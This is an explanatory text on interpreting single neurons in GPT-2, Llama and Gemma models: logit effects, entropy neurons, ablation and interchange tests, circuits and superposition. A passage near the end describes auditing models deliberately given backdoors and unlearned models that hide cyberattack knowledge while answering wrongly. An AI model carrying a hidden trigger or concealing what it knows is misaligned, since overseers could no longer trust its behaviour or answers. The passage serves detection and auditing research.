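Skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large if a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Three invented neurons with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens show how these numbers separate different roles:

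| Effect on the vocabulary | Role | Skew | Kurtosis | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | Prediction | 9.8 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | Suppression | −9.8 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Raises 500 by 1 and lowers 500 by 1 | Partition | 0 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-2 medium has neurons of all three types. One prediction neuron makes years more likely, and one suppression neuron makes tokens that contain an opening parenthesis less likely. One partition neuron raises the probability of tokens that begin with a space and lowers that of tokens that don't, so it favors starting a new word over continuing the current one. Almost all later-layer neurons that have close counterparts in models trained from other starting points belong to one of these types.

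Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onward, until a sudden shift towards suppression neurons near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found this in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia uses separate matrices to read tokens in and to produce logits, so GPT-2's use of one matrix for both is probably not the cause.

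A description based only on activations could mislead most for suppression neurons. A neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year, so its top-activating examples would suggest that it promotes years. A neuron that does promote years could easily get the same description and the same simulation score.

It seems odd for a model to suppress the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. The model has several neurons that promote years and several that suppress them, and together they may estimate the probability of a year better than any one neuron could. This is a reasonable interpretation of the pattern, but they didn't test it directly.

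The partition neuron's top-activating examples might show that a new word often follows, but not that the neuron shifts most of the vocabulary at once. A list of its 30 highest-scoring tokens would also be misleading, since it would contain 30 arbitrary words that begin with a space. This is a reason to look at the whole distribution of scores, not just the top.

### Neurons with almost no direct effect on the logits

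Training GPT-2 included a penalty on large weights, so a neuron with large weights should do something useful. Neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer of GPT-2 medium, has some of the largest weights in the model. Yet Gurnee and colleagues found that its static scores vary less from token to token than any other neuron's. No later layer can respond to its output, so by direct logit attribution it does almost nothing.

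They suspected that it works through the final layer norm, which divides the stream by the standard deviation of its entries. A neuron can increase that standard deviation by adding a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. The division then shrinks everything else in the stream. For example, suppose there are only two tokens, with logits 4 and 0 and probabilities 98% and 2%. If the standard deviation doubles, the logits become 2 and 0 and the probabilities become 88% and 12%, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order.

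Setting neuron 945 to larger and larger values spread the probabilities more evenly, raising their entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call it an entropy neuron. Neuron 2882 in layer 22 has output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction to neuron 945's, and it makes the model more confident. In some cases a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered entropy instead, so this account is incomplete.

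In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested whether six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small act through the layer norm's scale. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's error, once normally and once with the scale held fixed. Fixing the scale removed a large part of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons from the last layer.

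They also found that about 12 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream have almost no influence on the logits through the unembedding matrix. The six neurons write almost entirely into those 12. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work the same way in other models, including Llama 2 7B.

One of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11, is especially active on repeated text. When a 100-token passage is repeated, GPT-2 can predict most of the words in the repeat with great confidence. Preventing the neuron from rising above its usual activation during the repeat reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, making predictions slightly worse when the model is right but preventing large errors when it is confidently wrong. In one web text, the model confidently predicted that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", but the writer had misspelled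 the word as "Mesotheraphy". The neuron was active there and reduced the error.

This neuron lowers the model's confidence when it predicts a copy of earlier text. Someone who read only the neuron's activations might well describe it as "repeated text", which is partly right but wrongly suggests that it helps the model to copy. A list of promoted tokens would be no better, because the neuron doesn't favor particular tokens.

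Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change the model's confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, they affect the logits directly, but a list of their top tokens might contain only rare tokens with no common theme. The pattern becomes clear when we compare a neuron's effect on each token's logit with that token's frequency across the whole vocabulary.

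### Neurons that switch attention heads off

A neuron's output can also matter because of how a later attention head uses it. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1. Many heads often put nearly all their attention on a marker at the beginning of the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, that marker's contribution is about 1/19 as large as the average token's. A head that attends only to the marker is effectively off, because it adds very little to the stream.

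To find neurons that control this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the unembedding matrix with the weights of an attention head:

score = (W_Q · output weights) · k

Here W_Q is the head's query matrix, which helps determine where the head attends, and k is the marker's key vector. A positive score means that the neuron increases the head's attention to the marker and so weakens the head's effect, while a negative score means the opposite.

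Neuron 3594 in layer 4 has the highest score in its layer for head 0 of layer 5. Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's contribution only from that head's input. When the neuron's activation had been positive, removing it made the head attend less to the marker and increased the head's output, which confirms the role that the weights suggested.

Activations could at best identify the texts on which the neuron is active. Neither they nor the list of promoted tokens would show that the neuron affects an attention head, or which one. Finding this role requires comparing the neuron's output weights with the components that read its output.

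### Where the token list is least reliable

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small can reach the logits only through the layer norm and the unembedding, while a neuron in the first layer writes to a stream that 11 more layers will read and change. The first-layer neuron's output may be useful mainly to those layers, in which case its direct effect on the logits is little evidence of its role. Geva and colleagues found readable lists in every layer, but a readable list from an early layer is weaker evidence of what the neuron does to the final prediction. Neo and colleagues found that the neurons with the highest score for a single token tend to be in later layers, so they studied only the last five.

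The list can also mix several groups of tokens. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 of GPT-2 Large looked like a neuron for " though", but its activation was a poor guide to when the model would predict that word. The neuron also promotes " however", so the model often predicted that word instead. These two words are related, and a reader can easily see both on the list. But if a neuron promotes five unrelated groups, each may contribute only a few of the top 30 tokens, and the list may look meaningless.

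Some tokens rank high on a neuron's list for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. A token that rarely occurs in training can end up with an unusual row in the unembedding matrix, which gives it an extreme score for many unrelated neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the same strange tokens appear near the top of many neurons' lists.

### Separating the groups in one neuron

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to split a neuron's weights into several readable parts with ROTATE, a method that relies on kurtosis. In Llama 2 7B, they compared neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones. A vector with low kurtosis might then be a mixture of several vectors with high kurtosis.

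ROTATE takes one weight vector and repeats three steps:

1. It rotates the vector to increase the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original direction.
2. It records the new vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, and the tokens that stand out in it.
3. It hides those tokens from the next round, so that the search has to find a different group.

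After 50 rounds, the channels together account for nearly all of the original vector. The method needs no text, but without the hiding step, the search repeatedly finds nearly the same channel. The method also excludes the strange, rarely trained tokens from the start, because their extreme scores would otherwise steer the search toward them.

In one neuron of Llama 3.1 8B, the channels of the output weights include "follow", "orders" and a group with "submission" and "obedience". The words differ between channels, but their meanings are clearly related. Counting channels can therefore overstate how many unrelated things a neuron does. A similar problem arose when NeuronScope split college towns into three descriptions.

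Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, whose neurons are gated. Most of the tests used the gate vector, which helps determine when the neuron is active, rather than the output weights. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 sentences that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the sentences that fitted activated the neuron significantly more on average than those that didn't.

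| Share of descriptions that passed | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Best sparse autoencoder features | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

ROTATE did better than the alternatives in every comparison, but about half of its channels in Gemma failed. The test is fairly lenient, since a channel can pass even if many of the sentences that fit it don't activate the neuron. A simpler method, which takes the top 50 tokens of the original vector, hides them and repeats, had a pass rate of only 10% in Gemma. This is a reason not to rely on raw token lists for input weights, but it doesn't show how well they work for output weights.

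Avrahamy and colleagues inserted a neuron's output weight vector into the model in place of a word, using a prompt that leads the model to repeat words, and counted which words the model produced. Removing one channel from the vector reduced that channel's own words by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel increased them by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation. The method itself causes part of the drop, because removing a direction weakens the words it promotes most. Removing one channel also usually left the other channels' words in place, which is more informative.

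It is less clear that the neuron itself promotes a channel's words. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the original vector's top 200. Their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to the middle. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the channels reveal something the original vector's top tokens can't. But if output weights show the same pattern, the channels' contributions would largely cancel out, and the neuron would have little direct effect on most of those tokens.

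They also combined the channels of the two input-side vectors into descriptions of whole neurons and had a language model compare these with Choi and colleagues' descriptions. Given a text that activated the neuron, the judge chose the description that explained it better. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions in 63% to 69% of the comparisons. We would expect a method based on weights to help here, since it doesn't depend on the top-activating examples. But ROTATE's descriptions can be long lists. One that the judge preferred covers workplace interactions, code overrides, logins, compass directions and several other topics, and a list that broad has a good chance of fitting almost any text.

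ROTATE can also be used on ungated neurons like GPT-2's, but the study has no results for them. ROTATE would not explain an entropy neuron, because it searches only for directions that favor particular tokens.

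## Switching neurons off or changing their values

A neuron's output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream, but the addition matters only if later parts of the model respond to it. Researchers can test this by changing the neuron's activation while the model processes a text and checking whether the output changes. They call this an intervention.

### Information that a model never uses

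Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every French text and 0 on every English one, so its activation can be used to tell the two languages apart. Its output weights are (1, −1), so on French text it adds (3, −3) to a residual stream two numbers wide. If the rest of the model depends only on the sum of those two numbers, the neuron's contribution cancels out, and switching the neuron off would not change the model's output.

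In a real model the cancellation would hardly ever be exact, but a neuron can easily carry more information than the model uses. Finding information in a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. A neuron's activation depends on a residual stream that contains a lot about the text, so the activation will correlate with many properties of the text by accident. This is probably why Huang and colleagues could predict fairly well from 16 random neurons whether a text fitted a description.

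Huang and colleagues take the distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses from Antverg and Belinkov (2022). That paper, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticizes a common way of finding the neurons for a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the model's activations. They rank the neurons by how much the probe relies on them, then use the same probe to judge the ranking. A good result could come from a good ranking or just from a good probe, and it shows only that the top neurons encode the property, not that the model uses them. When Antverg and Belinkov changed the neurons' values and looked at the model's predictions, they found that the neurons that encode a property are not always the ones the model uses for it. They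 studied multilingual models of the same type as BERT, and their "neurons" were entries of the vector for each word, so their results are more a warning about method than evidence about GPT-2.

Researchers had found something similar in image models a few years earlier. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly each unit in several image classifiers preferred one class of picture:

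selectivity = (average on the favorite class − average on the other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues switched units off and found that selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's accuracy fell. Switching off units that seemed to detect a single class reduced accuracy no more than switching off units that were hard to interpret.

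Overall accuracy is a coarse measure of this, though. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, switching off a unit that matters only for recognizing cats can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network stops recognizing cats altogether.

The same problem comes up in the search for neurons that make a model refuse harmful requests. A probe that learns to separate harmful requests from safe ones may only be detecting a topic such as weapons. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both pictures and text, therefore labels each example by the model's response. As a first pass, a response counts as a refusal if it contains one of 17 standard phrases, such as "I cannot". But the study keeps only the harmful requests that the model refused and the safe ones that it answered, so the two groups still differ in content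 as well as in response. The labels therefore can't show whether a neuron is tied to harmful content or to refusal, and a later step tests this by changing the candidate neurons' activations.

### Three ways to change an activation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of texts. An interchange intervention replaces it with the neuron's activation on a different text.

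Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a good model continues with 2024. Suppose an automated description says that an invented neuron responds to years. Its activation is 4 at "2023" in this prompt and 3 at "2000" in "The year after 2000 is", and its average over ordinary text is 0.5. With w for its output weights, the interventions have these effects:

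| Intervention | Activation at "2023" | What the neuron adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4w |
| Zero ablation | 0 | nothing |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 0.5w |
| Interchange with "2000" | 3 | 3w |

If the model still answers 2024 after an ablation, the neuron isn't necessary for that answer on this prompt. If 2024 becomes much less likely, the neuron contributes to the answer, but we don't know how. It might represent the year, or only the fact that a number should come next.

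An interchange intervention is more informative because it comes with a prediction. If later layers rely on this neuron to know which year the prompt contains, then giving it its activation from the prompt about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues turn this into a strict definition. A neuron is causally explained by a description, for a given task, if every pair of prompts satisfies

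answer to the base prompt, with the neuron's activation taken from the source prompt = answer to the source prompt

In the example, the base prompt is about 2023 and the source prompt is about 2000. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that satisfy the equation. The model has to solve the task perfectly without intervention, since otherwise a wrong answer could just mean that the model is bad at the task.

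Finding the predicted effect in one task is strong evidence for a neuron's description. Failing to find it is weaker evidence against the description, because the neuron might have that effect in a task nobody has tried.

### Swapping activations in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues ran this test on OpenAI's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. They expected single neurons to have little effect, so they also grouped neurons with similar descriptions. Four concepts covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total.

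| Concept | Share of descriptions | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert 2 miles to kilometers |
| Verbs | 9% | Change "play" to "played" after "yesterday" |
| Locations | 4% | Continue "The capital of Canada is" |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Change "play" to "played" after "yesterday" |

They used two tasks for each concept because neurons with the same description can do different things. For example, "numerical values" could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that compares two numbers.

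For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of a growing share of them, from the top 1% up to all of them. One ranking used the scores of GPT-4's descriptions, one was random, and one used how closely a neuron's activation tracked the concept in the test prompts, being high on the concept's tokens and low on others.

On most tasks, including those involving verbs, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed GPT-2 XL's answers about as often as random neurons did. The descriptions of number neurons did better than chance, but neurons that tracked the concept's tokens did far better on every task. The descriptions' poor results aren't very surprising, since even the best-scoring ones had failed on more than a third of the new sentences that fitted them.

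Swapping every neuron in a layer did change the answers on all the tasks, with the largest effect in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, changing the answers required swapping neurons across several consecutive layers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, but in GPT-2 XL that 20% is 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior as predicted.

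The comparison between rankings puts the descriptions at a slight disadvantage, because the token-tracking ranking used the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 had seen only general web text. This could explain part of the gap between the rankings, but not why the descriptions did no better than random choice.

A neuron can also fail the test even though its description is true. The description "years" perfectly fits a neuron that is equally active on every year, but swapping its activation between the prompts about 2023 and 2000 would change nothing, because the two activations are the same. Later layers could still use this neuron to detect that the prompt contains a year. To show this, the source prompt would need to contain something other than a year, such as "college", and Huang and colleagues do allow for such words in their definition. But a vague description like "years" doesn't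 specify whether the neuron should pass on which year it is, so low accuracy could mean either that the description is false or that it is true but less specific than the task requires.

Single neurons in GPT-2 can have large effects, such as the one in GPT-2 Large that promotes " an". Copying its activation from the apple prompt to the lemon prompt was also an interchange intervention. This intervention succeeded where the others failed partly because the neuron is near the end of the model and promotes one token directly. The neuron also had to distinguish only two words, whereas a neuron for years would have to distinguish dozens of them with one number. The researchers also counted a partial change in the logits, while interchange intervention accuracy counts only a changed answer.

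### How an intervention can mislead

A neuron can matter even though switching it off changes nothing. The simplest reason is redundancy. Suppose a model prefers " an" to " a" by 3 logits, and two neurons each contribute 2 to that lead while everything else contributes −1:

| Neurons switched off | Lead of " an" over " a" | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | " an" |
| Either one | 1 | " an" |
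| Both | −1 | " a" |

When two neurons both support the model's choice, switching off either one alone can leave that choice unchanged, so a test that looks only at the choice would miss both. Measuring the chosen token's lead over the alternatives would reveal them, unless both act through a later neuron that needs only one of them to become fully active. In that case, the lead stays the same until both are off.

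Facts seem to have this kind of redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many of a model's neurons before it got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a fact can still be readable when it is spread across many neurons. But testing one neuron at a time will often show no effect.

Redundancy also affects interchange interventions. If a hundred neurons carry the year and we change one of them, the other 99 still indicate 2023, and the model will probably still answer 2024. This may well have happened in GPT-2 XL, where the answers changed more often when more neurons were swapped.

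Later layers can also compensate for a missing neuron, which researchers call self-repair. A backup neuron may become active only when the usual one is gone, so its role can't be seen in the normal model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* finds such backups by repeatedly switching off the neurons it has found and searching again.

Some compensation comes from the final layer norm rather than from backup neurons. Suppose a neuron contributes 6 to the right answer's lead before the norm divides by the standard deviation, everything else contributes 4, and the standard deviation is 2. The lead is then 10 / 2 = 5, and the neuron accounts for 3 of it. If switching the neuron off also lowers the standard deviation to 1.25, the remaining lead is 4 / 1.25 = 3.2. The lead drops by only 1.8, although no other neuron has changed. Holding the standard deviation fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues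 did in their work on entropy neurons, would give the full effect of 3.

An intervention can also exaggerate a neuron's importance by giving it a value it never normally has. Zero is a normal value for a GPT-2 neuron that is usually off, but not for one whose activation is between 2 and 3 on every text. Later layers may depend on that constant contribution, much as they would on a bias. Zero ablation could then do a lot of damage even though the neuron carries almost no information about the text.

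Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron's activation is 6 on half of all texts and 0 on the other half, its average is 3. An interchange intervention uses a real activation from one text but combines it with activations from another. One neuron then indicates 2000 while its neighbors indicate 2023, a combination that the model may never have encountered in training.

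Redundancy and compensation make a neuron look less important than it is, while setting it to unnatural values can make it look more important. A large effect from a realistic change is therefore good evidence that the model uses the neuron, but a small effect from changing one neuron doesn't show whether the model uses it.

### About 200 neurons for making verbs agree

If neurons work in groups, a natural next step is to look for the smallest group that suffices for some behavior. Arora and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence beginning, all of which require the model to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb:

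| Beginning | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The parents" | are | is |
| "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
| "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
| "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

Each beginning has a partner, such as "The parent", that differs in one noun and requires the other form. For each kind, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured the model's preference as the logit of the right form minus that of the wrong one.

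A circuit has to pass two tests. Faithfulness measures how much of the preference remains when only the circuit works normally and every other neuron is at its average. Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit's neurons are at their averages and all the others work normally. If P stands for the preference, the formulas are

faithfulness = (P with only the circuit − P with no neurons) / (P of the full model − P with no neurons)

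completeness = (P without the circuit − P with no neurons) / (P of the full model − P with no neurons)

"No neurons" here means that every neuron is set to its average value. Suppose the preference is 5 in the full model and 1 with no neurons. If it is 4.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6 / 4, or 0.9. If it is 1.2 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.2 / 4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

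The completeness test helps detect circuits that leave out redundant neurons. For example, a circuit containing only one of the two neurons that promote " an" might be fairly faithful. But the other neuron would maintain the model's preference for " an" after the circuit was removed, so completeness would be poor.

Testing every neuron in the model separately would take far too long. Arora and colleagues instead estimate every neuron's effect from gradients. A gradient is the slope of the preference with respect to a neuron's activation, meaning how fast the preference changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all neurons at once. The estimate is

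attribution = (activation on the original − activation on its partner) × slope

If a neuron has an activation of 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and a slope of 0.2, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest attributions.

The attribution can be wrong when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose the preference rises by 1 for each unit of activation until the activation reaches 2, and then stays flat. A neuron that goes from 0 on "The parent" to 4 on "The parents" raises the preference by 2, but its slope at 4 is zero, so its attribution is also zero. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two activations. Here the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct. But each point requires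 another backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten. The estimates are also noisy in deep models.

Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which needs only one backward pass. To calculate slopes, it replaces each curved function in the model with a straight line through zero that gives the same output at the actual input. In the example, that line passes through a preference of 2 at an activation of 4, so its slope is 0.5 and the attribution is again 2. The lines are approximations, but they affect only the choice of neurons. The researchers then tested the chosen circuits with ablations in the original model.

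With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons, roughly 0.04% of the neurons in the model, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

### Why earlier comparisons made neurons look worse

Earlier studies had mostly compared autoencoder features with the entries of a feed-forward layer's output, but these entries aren't neurons. The made-up neuron with output weights (0.2, 0, −0.4), for example, contributes to the first and third entries, and so do other neurons. If we can only keep or ablate whole entries, we can't keep this neuron without keeping parts of many others. An autoencoder trained on the same outputs can undo some of this mixing, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how readable the neurons are.

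Switching from outputs to activations closed most of the gap in size between circuits of neurons and circuits of features, as the hundredfold difference reported earlier suggests. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger, but changing the attribution method removed the remaining difference. Neurons had therefore looked worse than they were partly because of how researchers searched for them.

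The figure of 200, however, covers only the preference between two forms of one verb, so it leaves out neurons that raise both forms equally, perhaps because a verb should come next. The count also excludes the attention layers, which keep running while the neurons outside the circuit are held at their averages. Other behavior needs many more neurons. In Qwen, for example, Tigges and colleagues had to keep the strongest 7.8% of activations at each token to limit the rise in the model's overall prediction error to 2.9%.

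A circuit's connections are also far less sparse than its neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to stay above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons in a circuit do. They asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons, then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for producing the name of a capital, and one for producing "Austin".

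They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except the one for the concept of a state. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

One neuron in layer 23 had a strong effect by itself. According to its automated description, it activates on the word "is" in texts about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of them, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The description covers only when the neuron is active, but the intervention shows that it helps the model get from a state to its capital.

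Huang and colleagues looked for this kind of single-neuron effect in GPT-2 XL and did not find it. The scaling here stayed fairly close to natural values, so this result is stronger evidence than the group experiments, in which the researchers could choose any multiple up to four times the normal activation in either direction. But this neuron was the most influential one in a hand-picked group, so its effect doesn't show what a typical neuron does.

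The informal post *do we need sparsity afterall* reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. It selects neurons by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, much like the attribution above. The selected neurons also had sharper activation peaks, about 93% higher than average in standard deviations, which made them easier to interpret. Changing their activations could transfer a fact from one prompt to another, though larger changes brought diminishing returns. If the pattern holds more widely, the neurons that matter most for a given prompt may also be easier to interpret than the rest.

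### Using neurons to detect and steer

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Either an agent running on Anthropic's Claude or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and the J-lens, a tool for interpreting a neuron's output vector. The neurons themselves needed no further training or labeled examples.

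The researchers used neurons' activations to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar texts, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also used a neuron's output vector as a steering vector, adding it to the residual stream to change the model's behavior. This worked about as well as steering vectors trained by other methods.

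Both results are useful in practice, but both can hold even if the model doesn't use the neuron the way researchers do. The made-up French neuron would be a perfect detector of French even though the model ignores it. Steering shows that the output vector can affect behavior. But researchers can choose how strongly to add the vector and can add it in texts where the neuron would normally be off, so steering doesn't show that the neuron causes this behavior when nobody intervenes.

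Shone and Dunlap get closer to normal use by comparing each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately given some of the further-trained models hidden behaviors, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviors. The new behaviors seemed to reuse what the neurons already did before the extra training.

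They also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. These models still encode the facts but don't use them, and give wrong answers to questions about them. Someone who measured only the answers would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

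The positive results of 2026 are compatible with those from GPT-2 XL because the experiments select neurons differently. Huang and colleagues started from descriptions of when neurons are active and tested whether those neurons control the answer. Arora and colleagues started from neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer and looked at the descriptions afterwards. A model can easily have a few hundred neurons that control a behavior and thousands of others with similar descriptions that don't. Shone and Dunlap's success fits this explanation because they consider a neuron's output as well as what activates it.

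Researchers still disagree about whether single neurons are a good unit for studying causes. Huang and colleagues conclude that they aren't, while Arora and colleagues recommend trying neurons before anything more complicated. The models they studied differ too much for the existing results to settle the question. Llama 3.1 8B is about five times as large as GPT-2 XL and has gated neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a layer hold more concepts while still using few neurons at a time. Applying Arora and colleagues' attribution method to GPT-2 XL, on the tasks about years and capitals, would help to separate the effects of the model and the method. If a few hundred neurons turned out to control those answers, the 2023 attempt would have failed mainly because it didn't find them.

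## How far single neurons mix unrelated concepts

For several years, most interpretability researchers had a theoretical reason to expect little from single neurons. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, many neurons must help represent several concepts, and a better search method won't find a neuron that represents just one. In late 2026, several groups argued that this reasoning was mistaken, or at least that it applies much less to newer models.

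### The argument for superposition

The theoretical reason is the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues tested it in very small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The argument needs six premises:

1. Predicting text well takes more concepts than a layer has neurons. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and the web mentions far more people, places and set phrases than that.
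2. The network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations.
3. Most concepts are rare, so two particular concepts seldom occur together.
4. A space with many dimensions has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles than directions that are exactly at right angles. Concepts whose directions are nearly at right angles disturb each other only a little.
5. The nonlinear function can remove small disturbances by turning them into zeros.
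6. Training reduces the prediction error, so it will produce overlapping directions if the extra concepts help more than the occasional confusion hurts.

Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). The network adds the directions of the concepts that are present. To read a concept back, it takes the dot product of this sum with the concept's direction and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

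| Present | Sum of directions | Results for A, B and C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two values of −0.5 in the first row are interference, but they do no harm there because negative values are set to zero. When A and B occur together, each halves the other's result, and when all three occur, their results cancel to zero.

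Overlapping directions are better than separate axes only when the concepts are rare enough. If each concept is present with probability p, independently of the others, the overlapping directions have an average squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving A and B an axis each and always guessing the average for C has an error of p(1 − p). With p = 0.01, the overlapping directions have an error of 0.00015 and the separate axes 0.0099, about 65 times as much. With p = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, so separate axes are better. The errors are equal at p = 1/3.

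*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular essay on this research, describes a larger case in which a network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that such networks learn overlapping directions when the features are rare enough. This shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of it there is in GPT-2, where nobody knows the list of concepts in advance.

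The two dimensions in the example also differ from GPT-2 neurons, since no nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a GPT-2 neuron can't take large negative values. With two neurons that are either 0 or 1, a network could represent A by activating only the first neuron, B by activating only the second, and C by activating both. Later layers could tell the three apart unless A and B occurred together, which would produce the same activations as C. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find it active for both A and C and call it polysemantic.

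### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts at Anthropic to train models without superposition by forcing most neurons in a layer to be inactive at any one time. In the extreme case, only one neuron could be active, which makes overlapping combinations impossible. Many of the neurons were still hard to interpret.

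They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and a different token follows each. The loss at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. So training favors the neuron that mixes two situations, even though the model has no overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture would not produce language models whose neurons are all monosemantic.

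This matters for the later dispute, because an argument against superposition does not show that neurons are readable. A neuron can also look polysemantic only because the method used to read it missed what the texts that activate it have in common.

### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), from an earlier project led by Gurnee, used sparse probes to look for concepts in real language models. A sparse probe is a classifier that can use only a small number of neurons, k. If a probe with k = 1 recognizes French text about as well as one with k = 50, the model probably has a neuron for French. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is spread over many neurons. Sparse probes also have less room to memorize accidental correlations, a problem with ordinary probes.

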